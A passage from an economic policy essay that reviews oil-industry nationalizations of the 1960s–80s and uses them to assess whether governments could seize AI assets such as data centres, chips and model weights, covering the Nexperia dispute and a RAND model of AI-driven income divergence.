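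The main reason was that the world had come to need the oil too much. The historian Clark calculates that a group of Middle Eastern and African producers, including Iran, Saudi Arabia, Libya and Algeria, supplied 39% of the world's oil in 1970, up from 24% in 1960, while American wells could no longer meet American demand. There were also more buyers outside the seven largest companies, such as smaller American firms and the state oil companies of France and Italy.

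Libya first showed how weak the oil companies had become. In 1970 it ordered Occidental Petroleum, an American company with hardly any other oil outside the United States, to cut production. Occidental soon accepted a higher price and a higher tax rate. The other companies in Libya followed, and governments around the Gulf then demanded similar terms.

The oil-producing countries turned first to taxes and soon afterwards to taking ownership. Algeria had already taken the refining and distribution businesses of Mobil and Esso in 1967, and in February 1971 it took 51% of the French companies' oil production. That December, Libya seized BP's share of a large field to punish Britain for not preventing Iran from occupying three islands in the Gulf. Iraq nationalized its main northern fields in June 1972, and avoided a complete boycott by letting the French company that had owned part of them keep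 buying its share of the oil.

The Gulf monarchies preferred to buy stakes in the foreign companies' oil operations. In 1972 the companies agreed to sell them 25% at once and a majority by the early 1980s. Kuwait's parliament thought this was too slow, and after oil prices rose in 1973 nobody kept to the timetable.

| Country | What the government took | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 51% of French companies' oil production, 1971 | Agreed sums, partly offset by back taxes |
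| Libya | BP's field, 1971; 51% of most other companies and all of some, 1973–74 | Book value for companies that agreed; later settlements for others |
| Iraq | Northern fields, 1972; the rest by the end of 1975 | For the northern fields, 15 million tonnes of oil; the companies paid £141 million in back claims |
| Kuwait | 60% in 1974; the rest in 1975 | About $112 million, then about $50 million |
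| Venezuela | The whole industry, January 1976 | About $1 billion, mostly in bonds |
| Saudi Arabia | 25% in 1973; 60% in 1974; all by 1980 | Book value |

Host governments owned 2% of the oil produced in the countries of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1970, 20% in 1973 and 80 to 90% by the end of 1980, according to *The Changing Structure Of The International Oil Market* (1982) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The daily production owned by the major companies fell from 25.5 million barrels in 1973 to 9.7 million in 1981. *OPEC's Decade* (1984), by the Middle East research group MERIP, puts the international companies' share of world production at 94% in 1970 and 41% in 1981. The share of the seven largest fell from 61% to 22%.

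### What the companies were owed

The governments claimed that no contract could take away their right to the oil. In 1962 the United Nations General Assembly declared that peoples have "permanent sovereignty" over their natural resources. Under the resolution, a state could nationalize foreign property for a public purpose if it paid "appropriate" compensation under its own rules and international law. Western governments could vote for this because they took "appropriate" to mean full compensation.

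In December 1974 the UN General Assembly made that reading much harder to defend by adopting a charter on the economic rights of states. The charter let a nationalizing state consider its own laws and any circumstances it thought relevant when setting compensation, and it left disputes to that state's courts unless both sides agreed otherwise. It passed by 120 votes to 6, with the United States, Britain and West Germany among those opposed. Assembly resolutions don't bind states as treaties do, so the vote showed what most governments believed but didn't settle what the law required.

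The companies claimed "prompt, adequate and effective" payment, a formula that the American secretary of state Cordell Hull had used against Mexico in 1938. In practice this meant the market value of the business, including its future profits, paid in money the owner could spend elsewhere. The host governments usually offered book value, which is what the company had spent on its equipment less wear and tear. If the company in the earlier example had spent 100 and half of that had worn out, it would receive 50 instead of 440, and the government's gain would be 170 before other penalties.

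Governments and companies disagreed about what the companies had owned. Governments argued that the oil in the ground had always belonged to the nation, so the companies owned only wells and pipes and had no right to future profits. Many of the old concessions also came from rulers who depended on foreign protection, which made the agreements look less voluntary. The companies replied that a concession was a contract to produce oil for decades, and that they had paid for many dry wells to find the good ones. Compensation at book value gave them nothing for that risk.

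Most settlements were much closer to the host governments' position. BP and the American company Gulf asked for $2 billion for their last 40% of Kuwait's oil and accepted about $50 million. Arbitrators later awarded some companies more. No reliable total exists, since GAO's *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment* found it virtually impossible to establish the total value of the seized American investments.

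Paying book value also made many takings affordable. Gordon pointed out in *Expropriation Threats of Expropriation and Developmental Policy* that developing countries often did not have the resources to pay what the owners demanded. If Hull's formula had prevailed, most of these governments could have taken over their oil only slowly, by purchase.

### Which governments seize, and when

Expropriation was rarer than the oil nationalizations suggest. Kobrin found that fewer than 5% of foreign-owned firms in developing countries lost their property between 1960 and 1976, according to Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*. Kobrin also counted "acts", each covering all the firms that a government took in one industry in one year, so one act could be the taking of a single giant copper company in Chile or of 233 tea estates in Sri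 Lanka. On this count, 79 developing countries carried out 598 acts between 1960 and 1985, according to Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*. Of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries, 28 carried out 374 of the acts.

Kennedy found that 19 of those 28 governments came to power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence, and most ruled countries where foreigners owned the banks or the main natural resource. They saw old contracts as the work of discredited rulers. The inequality above covers only financial gains and losses, but many of these governments also expropriated to end dependence on foreigners, and they might have accepted a financial loss to do so.

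Money still explains much of the timing of oil nationalizations. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin collected 73 oil nationalizations from 1960 to 2002 and compared each country with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting national trait. They found that governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was above its long-run trend and when rulers faced fewer checks on their power. A later version of their paper, *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), extended the data to 2006 with the same result.

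When the oil price is high, a government could raise the tax on a foreign company instead of seizing its assets. VoxEU's *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism* argues that high prices can still lead to seizure because the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer. The government and the company could agree in advance on a tax that rises with the price, but nobody can make the government keep to it. Only the prospect of future revenue from a well-run field restrains the government, and when the price is very high, the immediate gain from seizure can outweigh that revenue.

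Stroebel and van Benthem obtained the tax terms of 2,468 contracts in 38 countries and used a simulator to calculate what each company would pay at different oil prices. A contract can insure the country against low prices by having the company pay a steady amount when oil is cheap and keep more of the profit when it is expensive. But a government is most tempted to seize the field when oil is expensive. Companies therefore gave more of this insurance to countries that would lose more by seizing a field, such as those with strong courts, and less to countries that could run the fields themselves. In nearly all the contracts, tax rose in a straight line with the price.

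Stroebel and van Benthem argue that even the best possible contract will allow some seizures, because the company doesn't know exactly how much a government would suffer from one. Terms that would deter the most reckless government would give the others too little insurance. The paper's data leave out the OPEC countries, which took most of the oil in the 1970s.

Governments were also more likely to nationalize oil in the year after other countries had done so. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, found this by studying 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and estimating the chance that a government would set up a majority state-owned oil company in a given year. Mahdavi argues that the first government to act tests whether the companies and their home governments will retaliate, and if the punishment is mild, others can follow at less risk. Prices and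 OPEC membership mattered too. A very large price shock raised the chance of nationalization from about 1% to 4%, and joining OPEC raised it from 1% to nearly 5%.

Mahdavi accounted for the oil price, so high prices alone do not explain the waves. But some of them could still have a common cause, for example if several governments independently noticed that Western power was declining. Founding a state oil company is also a broad measure of nationalization. It includes Canada, which founded one in 1975 but had no quarrel with a dominant foreign power on the scale of Algeria's or Iraq's.

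Seizures became much rarer after the mid-1970s, and Minor (1994) found that the decline continued to 1992. Kobrin thought seizures declined because governments had by then taken most of the mines and oil fields they wanted, had learned to control foreign companies through regulation, and needed foreign money to pay their debts. When oil prices rose again in the 2000s, seizures returned in Venezuela, Bolivia and Ecuador.

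### How well governments ran the oil fields

In the earlier example, the state company earned 80 where the foreign company had earned 100, but the real difference may have been larger. *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"* (Çakır Melek, 2014), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, compared barrels produced per worker, relative to the United States, in the five years before and after four nationalizations. Relative productivity fell by 30% in Algeria, 34% in Venezuela, 53% in Peru and 60% in Colombia.

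The loss of foreign experts was probably one cause. In Algeria, foreigners held 98% of managerial and engineering jobs in 1962 and 28% in 1971. The state companies also hired many more local workers without producing more oil. The figures probably exaggerate the damage, because American productivity rose in the same period and a government may deliberately pump less oil to keep the price up. But the largest falls were in Peru and Colombia, which did not belong to OPEC.

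The prospect of nationalization hurt Venezuela before the government seized any assets. The government had stopped granting new concessions in the late 1950s, and the companies foresaw nationalization, so they explored less, sent foreign staff home and pumped the existing fields harder. In Çakır Melek's model of the industry, nationalization and the long anticipation of it reduced profits between 1961 and 1980 by 65%. A sudden seizure would have cost more at first but less in the long run. The model takes the world oil price as given, so it leaves out anything Venezuela gained by helping OPEC raise it.

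A government can profit from the power to seize foreign assets without using it. In the late 1960s the United States, Britain and France largely stopped using force to protect their companies' property. *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2026) studies 7,450 oil and gas fields that began production between 1960 and 1999. It compares companies from those three countries with companies from other rich countries, before and after the change, in places with strong and weak legal institutions.

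Where institutions were weak, the American, British and French companies began producing two to four years later than before and put off paying taxes. Investing gradually and promising higher taxes later gives a government a reason to wait, because a company that builds everything at once leaves it a complete field to seize. The delays cost the average host country more than $1 billion a year, but the governments' share of the profits rose by 20 percentage points, which left them better off overall. Since every field in the sample had at least one multinational owner, much of this gain came from the threat of seizure rather than seizure itself.

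Seizing one industry can also frighten investors in others. In *How does expropriation affect FDI?*, Lucke and Rehfeldt (2022) estimated how much foreign direct investment several South American countries would have received without their recent oil and gas seizures. Each estimate was a weighted average of investment in similar countries that had seized nothing. Bolivia and Venezuela received far less investment than estimated, and Ecuador probably did too. Argentina's 2012 seizure made little difference, because investors had stayed wary since the government defaulted on its debts in 2001.

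Expropriation seems to deter oil companies less than other investors. *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) reports that natural resources made up 35% of foreign direct investment in countries that had recently expropriated, compared with 16% in other developing countries. An oil company has to invest where there is oil, while a shoe manufacturer can choose among dozens of countries.

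### What the takings capped

The nationalizations ended the companies' ownership of most of the oil in OPEC countries, and the profits from producing it went to the host governments. But the companies hardly shrank. According to MERIP, the five largest American ones earned $3.8 billion in 1972 and $9.1 billion in 1982, about a seventh of the profits of the 500 largest American industrial firms in both years. Adjusted for inflation, their profits were roughly the same in 1982 as in 1972.

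One reason is that the major oil companies had kept their refining and sales businesses. In the early 1980s less than 8% of refining capacity outside the communist countries was in OPEC states. The major companies still made about 40% of sales of petrol and other oil products, a share that had declined only slightly. A state oil company could pump crude oil, but it usually still needed a company such as Exxon or Shell to refine it and sell it to drivers. Many of the former owners also kept the right to buy oil from the fields they had lost.

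The oil companies also moved their investment to safer places. GAO staff who visited 21 oil companies heard that the growing power of Middle Eastern governments had given the companies a strong incentive to look elsewhere. Oil companies spent more than $175 billion on exploration and production in the United States alone between 1973 and 1982, according to MERIP's *Restructuring the World Energy Industry* (1984). OPEC's price increases made this investment worthwhile. By the end of the 1970s a barrel from Alaska earned its owners nearly $10, or 10 to 20 times the profit on a Middle Eastern barrel.

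Those figures imply that the companies made only about 50 cents to a dollar on a Middle Eastern barrel when oil sold for $18 or more. Taxes and higher official prices had already moved nearly all the profit to the host governments, so taking the remaining shares in the fields added little income and mattered more for control. Once the Saudi government controlled production, it could cut output from 10.5 million barrels a day to around 7 million to support the price, which a private company would have had less reason to do.

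The home countries' economies lost very little from the change of ownership. The $3.8 billion that the five American companies earned in 1972, at home and abroad, was about 0.3% of American GDP. Even if foreign governments had taken all of it, the United States' share of world income would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Its share of world output, which never included the foreign fields, fell only from 22% in 1973 to 21% in 1980 on Maddison's estimates.

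Higher oil prices shifted far more income than the seizures did. The US International Trade Commission puts the average OPEC price at $3.39 a barrel in 1973, $11.29 in 1974 and $34.50 in 1981. The American bill for imported oil rose from $8.3 billion in 1973 to $82 billion in 1981, or from about 0.6% to 2.6% of GDP. As a share of GDP, that increase was more than six times the five companies' total earnings in 1972. The first price rise didn't depend on state ownership, since host governments owned only a fifth of OPEC oil in 1973.

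Even so, the higher price didn't lower the American share of world output by much. Under the proportional-loss rule, the effect on that share depended on how heavily the United States relied on oil compared with other countries. Japan, Western Europe and most poor countries imported oil too, and many of them relied on it more.

The high price also shrank OPEC's market. Consumers used less oil, and new fields opened in Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea. OPEC's production fell from 31 million barrels a day in 1979 to about 17 million in 1982.

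### Where the oil money went

The governments that had taken the oil could not spend all the money at home. MERIP calculates that the United Arab Emirates accumulated a surplus of $101 billion between 1973 and 1982. The oil exporters bought Western machinery, weapons and construction services, and put much of the rest into Western banks and government bonds, a process economists called *recycling*. In 1974 the US Treasury quietly arranged for Saudi Arabia to buy American bonds outside the normal auctions.

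Recycling sent much of the capital back to the countries that had just lost the oil. The exporters received interest, but American companies and the American government used the money. Western banks also lent a large part of the exporters' deposits to developing countries such as Mexico and Brazil, which ran into a debt crisis in 1982.

The safest of these assets, short-term American government bonds, paid about 7.5% a year on average from 1974 to 1980, while American prices rose by about 9% a year. A government that kept its oil money in these bonds therefore lost purchasing power. It might have done better to leave some of the oil in the ground, and Kuwait cut its production in the 1970s partly for this reason.

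MERIP argued that the money could have bought the oil exporters much more power. By its estimate, the Emirates' surplus alone would have paid for more refining capacity than the world had. The exporters may have feared that Western governments would confiscate refineries in a future conflict, though MERIP pointed out that the same fear had not stopped them from depositing money in Western banks.

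Some governments did later buy into the businesses they had depended on. GAO's *World Oil Market* describes OPEC countries that wanted refineries and sales networks in their customers' countries. After the British government sold its last shares in BP in 1987, Kuwait's state investment office built up a stake of almost 22% in the company, which had once owned half of Kuwait's oil. The British government decided this gave a foreign state too much influence and in 1988 ordered Kuwait to reduce the stake to 9.9%.

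## Judging whether AI assets can be seized as oil fields were

Few AI assets are like a finished oil well, which stays in place and needs little help from its owner. A government that seized an American company's data centre in Frankfurt would get a building that lasts, chips that age within a few years, and perhaps no AI model.

### What a government could take

| Asset | Where it is | How long it keeps its value | What it needs from the owner |
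|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre buildings and power supply | In the laggard country | Decades | Almost nothing |
| Chips | In those buildings, unless the owner removes them | A few years | Replacements, repairs, perhaps remote permission to run |
| Model weights | Often only in the leader's country | Months to a few years | Updates, and the keys to encrypted copies |
| Local subsidiaries | In the laggard country | Until the parent company stops the service | The service itself |
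| Patents | In the laggard's legal system | Up to 20 years, less in a fast-moving field | Know-how that the patent leaves out |
| Robot factories | In the laggard country | Perhaps ten years or more | Spare parts, software, perhaps remote permission to run |
| Firms that supply the leader | Mainly in the laggard country | As long as their engineers stay | Orders, and some parts |

A data centre's building and grid connection are the AI assets most like an oil well, because the owner can't remove them and local engineers can run them. But they earn little without chips, which account for most of the cost of an AI data centre. The large American cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, and a chip can lose most of its market value sooner if newer ones do the same work for much less money. An owner who fears seizure can also remove the chips. Nvidia, which designs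 most AI chips, said in 2025 that its products contained no kill switch, so seized chips would probably keep running, but the leader's government could require one in later designs.

Model weights, the trained parameters of an AI system, are harder to seize. An American company can serve German customers from Texas and keep no copy in Germany. If it does keep one there, it can encrypt it and delete it at the first sign of a raid. A government that did seize the weights could copy them as often as it liked, which it could not do with an oil field. The company would still have the original, so the leader would lose only sales. The government's gain would also be modest at today's gap between American and Chinese models. If open-weight models trail the best American ones by about seven months, seizing a model would give the government its capabilities roughly seven months before a free equivalent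 appeared.

A local subsidiary may own little besides an office, some contracts and a bank balance. Seizing its patents would give the government the right to use its inventions, but not the skill to make them work. During the First World War, the US government confiscated German chemical patents and licensed them to American firms. The economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that American inventors later patented about 20% more in the affected fields than they otherwise would have. Yet DuPont struggled to make German dyes until it hired chemists away from Bayer. AI companies keep many of their best methods as trade secrets, so seizing their patents would yield even less.

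Robot factories would be the most tempting assets to seize, provided they kept working. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, then found that someone had locked it remotely. Russian airlines had more success with the more than 400 foreign-owned planes they kept that year. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts, but the airlines kept most of the planes flying with parts from intermediaries or other planes. A seized robot factory could be usable or useless, depending on whether its owner had built in a lock.

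### What a seized data centre is worth

Suppose a seized data centre would earn 100 in its first year. The owner sends no more chips or models, and the yield then halves every year. At the 10% discount rate of the oil example, the data centre is worth

100 / (1 − 0.5/1.1) ≈ 183

If the government leaves the owner in place and collects 20 a year in tax forever, the tax is worth 220. By the seizure inequality, the government loses 37 before any penalties if it seizes the data centre, whereas it gained 220 by seizing the oil field.

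The tax is worth more than seizure only if the owner keeps replacing the chips for more than about 19 years, the time the tax takes to match the 183 from seizure. If the owner would leave after ten years, the tax is worth only 135, which is 48 less than seizure before penalties. Automated businesses can easily move, as Trammell points out, and this makes seizure more attractive as well as making taxes harder to collect. A president who looks only five years ahead would choose seizure, which is worth 180 over that period, compared with 83 for the tax.

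Halving the yield may also be too pessimistic for a country that has lost all access to the leader's AI. An old chip can still do the same calculations as when it was new. Its market value falls because newer chips do them more cheaply, but a hospital that can't use newer chips may find it very valuable.

Another weakness of seizing data centres is that it limits the leader's income only once, because the company will put its next chips somewhere else. A tax that the company tolerates takes some of that income every year.

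### When AI assets look more like oil

If taxing an asset is worth 220 and seizing it would yield 100 in the first year, the two options are worth the same before penalties when the yield falls by 40% each year. A slower decline favours seizure.

| Asset | First-year yield | Yearly change in yield | Value if seized | Value of taxing it | Gain from seizure before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
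| Data centre without outside help | 100 | −50% | 183 | 220 | −37 |
| Data centre running open-weight models | 80 | −25% | 251 | 220 | 31 |
| Data centre with a second supplier | 40 | None | 440 | 220 | 220 |
| Robot factory that keeps working | 100 | −10% | 550 | 220 | 330 |
| Oil field | 80 | None | 880 | 660 | 220 |

The numbers for the AI assets are assumptions. In the second row, free models are somewhat worse than the owner's, so the data centre earns less at first. But better free models keep appearing and get more work out of the same chips, so the yield falls more slowly. The gain of 31 is so small that a modest penalty would cancel it.

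In the third row, another country sells the government new chips and models for 60 a year, which leaves 40 and makes the seizure as profitable as taking the oil field. Seizure would earn at least as much as the tax as long as the supplier charged no more than 80 a year. Chinese companies could be that supplier against an American leader if they had enough chips to spare. But a leader far enough ahead to dominate the world economy would probably have no close rival to act as the second supplier.

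Seizing the robot factory looks better than seizing an oil field, but only if the factory keeps running. If the owner can switch it off permanently, the government has given up 220 in tax for scrap metal. Seizure breaks even when the chance of this is 60%. A factory that could build more robots and its own spare parts would be worth much more than the table shows. If its yield grew by 5% a year, it would be worth 2,200. The owner would have a strong reason to build in a way to disable such a factory, or to keep it in the owner's own country.

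### Which industries governments have seized

Past seizures mostly fit this reasoning. In Hajzler's figures for developing countries, 17 of the 49 acts of expropriation between 1990 and 2006 were in mining and oil, which produced only 6 or 7% of output in the countries with data. Seven were in manufacturing, which had between a quarter and just over a third of foreign direct investment. Manufacturers were less safe in the 1970s, when they accounted for 27% of the 423 acts, more than the oil industry did.

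Another seven of the 49 acts were in utilities such as electricity and water. Hajzler notes that utilities resemble mines and oil fields because the government decides who may invest and can influence how much investors earn. A data centre that served local customers from a fixed site would have something in common with a power station, but its hardware would need replacing about every five years, more often than a power station's turbines.

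In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), Stephen Kobrin studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He used the parent company's ownership share as a sign of how well it had bargained. Vernon's obsolescing bargain, in which the investor loses power once its money is sunk, did not hold for manufacturing in general. Host governments could gain power where the technology was mature and the factory did not depend much on the company's operations elsewhere. Where technology kept changing and production crossed many borders, the company lost power very slowly and might even gain some.

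Ownership is an imperfect measure, since a company can own all of a subsidiary and still pay heavy taxes. The result also concerns American manufacturers in developing countries, whereas some AI laggards are rich countries with strong engineering industries. But both conditions that protected manufacturers apply to AI today. The oil industry's history also supports the explanation, because companies regained some of their power when production moved to deep water and difficult fields.

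Even ordinary oil fields needed skilled people, and governments had time to train them. Çakır Melek reports that foreigners made up 53% of Algeria's oil workforce in 1962 and only 5% in 1971. Algerians could take over most of the work in those nine years, with some loss of productivity, because oil fields changed little. A seized AI system would be obsolete by the time engineers had spent nine years learning to run it.

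### What happened at Nexperia

The Dutch government's intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia shows what can happen when a government takes control of one part of an international production chain. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, and makes simple chips that carmakers buy in huge numbers. Its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, also controlled Wingtech. According to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025), American officials warned the Netherlands in June 2025 that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed.

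On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. The order allowed the minister to block or reverse decisions by Nexperia that might harm the company or Europe's chip supply (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The government said that Zhang had been improperly moving technology, money and other assets to a foreign entity. In a separate case brought by members of Nexperia's board, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and transferred all but one of the company's shares to a trustee.

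None of this was expropriation in the usual sense, since the state didn't take ownership. But a Dutch minister had no power over Nexperia's packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, China, and a full seizure would have met the same problem. Nexperia makes its wafers, the silicon discs it cuts into chips, in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its shipments came from the Dongguan plant. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* attributes that figure to the head of Nexperia's Chinese business.

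In October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Carmakers in several countries ran low on chips, and Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico, according to AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025). China lifted the ban after President Trump met Xi Jinping late that month. The minister suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes China's steps to restore supply as "a show of goodwill" and the suspension as a constructive response.

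The company stayed split after the suspension because the court's measures remained in force. The Chinese plants could no longer get European wafers, and the Dutch headquarters had lost the use of those plants. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and found that the split had severely disrupted production and put deliveries at risk, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*.

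Each half has since tried to replace the other. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reports that the Chinese business now has complete domestic supply chains for two kinds of chip. Its new, larger wafers each yield more than twice as many chips, and it has cut some prices. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that the Chinese half has newer technology than it had before the dispute. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia was "totally oversubscribed" in November 2026. That shortage has another cause, however, as suppliers are shifting capacity to AI data centres.

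Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court allowed the officials it had appointed to look for new investors, and ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them. Wingtech, which plans to appeal, says it faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It also says the officials want to leave it with only the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they have not decided to reduce its stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

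The Dutch government may have kept some technology in Europe that would otherwise have left. But replacing the missing wafers took about 11 months, even though they were for some of the simplest chips in the world and the country had many other chipmakers. Advanced AI chips depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, and neither side of a similar split could replace those within a year.

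### Companies that supply the leader

A laggard's most valuable targets may be companies it already hosts and that the leader needs. A newsletter post from Forethought, the research group that published Davidson's essay, advises middle powers such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands to use their position as suppliers of chips and chip-making equipment rather than build their own frontier AI. It also advises them to be ready to sell to China if the United States denies them access to its best AI.

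This plan doesn't require a government to seize anything. The Dutch government already decides through export licences where ASML may send its most advanced machines. In 2019, under American pressure, it let a licence for a sale to China lapse before ASML had delivered the machine. Nationalizing ASML would give the government the company's profits, a large share of which now goes to American shareholders, but little extra power over its exports.

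A Dutch seizure of ASML could also split the company, much as Nexperia split. ASML's most advanced machines use light-source technology from its subsidiary in San Diego, which the American government could take or shut off. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, so the Dutch would need German cooperation too. ASML's engineers could also resign and take their knowledge with them.

A reader of the Forethought post suggested that Britain could take over two British companies, the AI laboratory DeepMind and the chip designer Arm. Seizing DeepMind would take it from Google, but its models run on Google's computers, many of them abroad, and its researchers could leave. Arm's main owner is the Japanese company SoftBank, so seizing it would mostly take money from another laggard. Arm's customers also already have the designs they have licensed.

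A government has a better reason to intervene when an owner is about to move such a company abroad, and the Dutch government gave this kind of reason at Nexperia. It can block the transfer without having to run the business. Spending money to persuade a company to stay may be safer still. In 2024, when ASML was considering expanding outside the Netherlands, the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and electricity in the Eindhoven region, where ASML has its headquarters.

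## Choosing when to act and with whom

The Dutch government could refuse ASML an export licence at any time, but a refusal would do more harm to a leader that is slightly ahead than to one that is already too far ahead to catch. It would also do more harm if Japan, Germany and South Korea withheld their own chip-making supplies at the same time.

In a RAND report of February 2026, Tobias Sytsma tried to measure the losses from waiting. Sytsma modelled a leader and a single follower that start with equal income per head, and asked when an early lead in AI fades and when it keeps growing.

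### How a lead fades or grows

The model tracks four gaps between the two blocs. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap is how much more work AI does in the leader's economy. The hardware gap covers chips, data centres and electricity, and the capital gap covers all other machines and buildings. Together they determine the gap in income per head:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

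Each Δ is the leader's lead in logarithms, where y is income per head, κ is capital, x is technology and z is deployment. Sytsma sets capital's share of income, α, at 0.3. If a bloc wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, the hardware gap replaces Δz.

Each gap widens the others. Firms use better AI more widely, wide use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware to run it on. Copying and saturated markets help narrow the gaps.

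Suppose the leader is 10% ahead in both technology and deployment, and a fifth of each lead would fade every year if nothing renewed it. The technology lead then loses 2 points a year. If wide use of AI adds 1 point back, the lead shrinks to 9%. If it adds 3 points, the lead grows to 11%. Let better technology do as much for deployment, and both leads shrink in the first case and grow in the second. In general, they grow if

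βρ > λxλz

Here β is how strongly deployment improves technology, ρ is how strongly technology raises deployment, and the two λs are the rates at which the leads fade on their own. In the growing case, β × ρ (0.3 × 0.3) is greater than the product of the two λs (0.2 × 0.2).

A lead can also grow through hardware. The follower copies the leader's AI but can't afford as many machines to run it on, so the leader stays richer and buys still more machines. A lead grows fastest with self-improving AI, where a better system speeds up work on the next one. The technology lead then grows by itself, and the income gap widens even if the other feedbacks are weak.

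### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most of the unknown quantities at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start ranged from three months to two years. In half the runs investors quickly built whatever capital the more productive economy could use, and in the other half they did so slowly. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader's income per head reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

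| Head start | Fast capital adjustment | Slow capital adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

To reach a hundredfold gap in output per person in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the two blocs had equal populations, the leader would then produce 99% of their combined output. The United States has only about 4% of the world's people, so the same gap with everyone else would give it roughly 80% of world output.

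The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In the rest, the gap was still widening after 20 years but was usually small, with the leader about 30% richer on average.

The percentages in the table depend heavily on how often Sytsma's ranges produced self-improving AI, so they are not forecasts. The technology lead's own growth rate was equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50 a year, so about five eighths of the runs had a positive rate, which represents self-improving AI. More than three quarters of those roughly 2,500 runs (1,942) reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the remaining 1,500 or so (82). Someone who gave self-improving AI a 20% chance but accepted the rest of the model would expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time instead of half the time.

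RAND lists capital controls among the frictions that could slow capital adjustment. With a 12-month head start, slow adjustment lowered the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 57% to 46%. But the follower caught up in about a fifth of runs whether capital adjusted quickly or slowly, so slow adjustment mostly postponed the divergence. The 11-point difference probably overstates the effect of capital controls, because the model slows investment in both blocs, whereas a German limit on foreign purchases wouldn't stop Americans from investing American savings in Texas.

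### Acting after the gap has opened

In the runs that reached the hundredfold gap, Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader had five times its income. The two start out equal in these runs, so the fivefold gap has no direct counterpart in today's statistics, where Americans already have seven or eight times the average income of everyone else.

The follower can choose between two packages. "Ecosystem containment" limits the leader's access to markets through procurement rules, technical standards and restrictions on suppliers. It is the closest thing in the model to a trade barrier. "Full-stack denial" withholds advanced chips and other supplies that the leader needs to improve its AI and expand its hardware. The ranges below reflect weak, medium and strong versions of each package.

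| Package | Runs | Hundredfold gap prevented | Average delay where it still came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market limits | Self-improving AI | 0.3–0.8% | 0–0.1 years |
| Market limits | Other | 10–19% | 0.4–1.3 years |
| Denial of inputs | Self-improving AI | 3–12% | 0.4–1.3 years |
| Denial of inputs | Other | 30–93% | 2.6–6.9 years |

Limits on market access did almost nothing against self-improving AI because they don't affect its source. Denial does affect it, but only slightly. Strong denial lowers the growth rate of the technology lead by 0.06 a year, and in many runs the rate was several times that. A more drastic embargo would presumably do better, so the 12% reflects Sytsma's choice of what counts as strong. The figures for the other runs come from only about 80 cases.

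RAND's summary of the work concludes that weak action taken early beats strong action taken late. This holds best for self-improving AI. In those runs, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early enough, twice as many as when it began at the fivefold mark. In the other runs, strength also mattered a great deal. Strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial when both began at the fivefold mark, and starting it somewhat earlier made little difference.

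Laggards may have a few years to organise. In cases where the gap reached a hundredfold, it took a median of about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without, though the fastest cases took three. A gap that grew at a constant percentage rate to a hundredfold in ten years would pass fivefold after about three and a half. Growth in the model's gaps tends to accelerate, so they would pass fivefold somewhat later and leave less time before reaching a hundredfold.

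The model leaves out trade in goods and services, third countries, alliances and reprisals. Its interventions cost the follower nothing, so they always pass the proportional-loss rule, which a real import ban might fail. It also treats what a bloc produces as its income, so it can't be used to test expropriation. In its equations, a widening gap keeps widening forever. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would settle at some very large but finite size.

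### Why one country's barrier leaks

In the model, the follower is one bloc with one policy. In reality, the laggards are well over a hundred governments, and a company that loses one market can often sell more in another. Suppose ten countries buy AI from a single American company, and demand in each is p = 10 − q, as in the earlier example of a single seller. The company has only enough chips to serve 20 subscriptions in total, so it sells 2 in each country at a price of 8.

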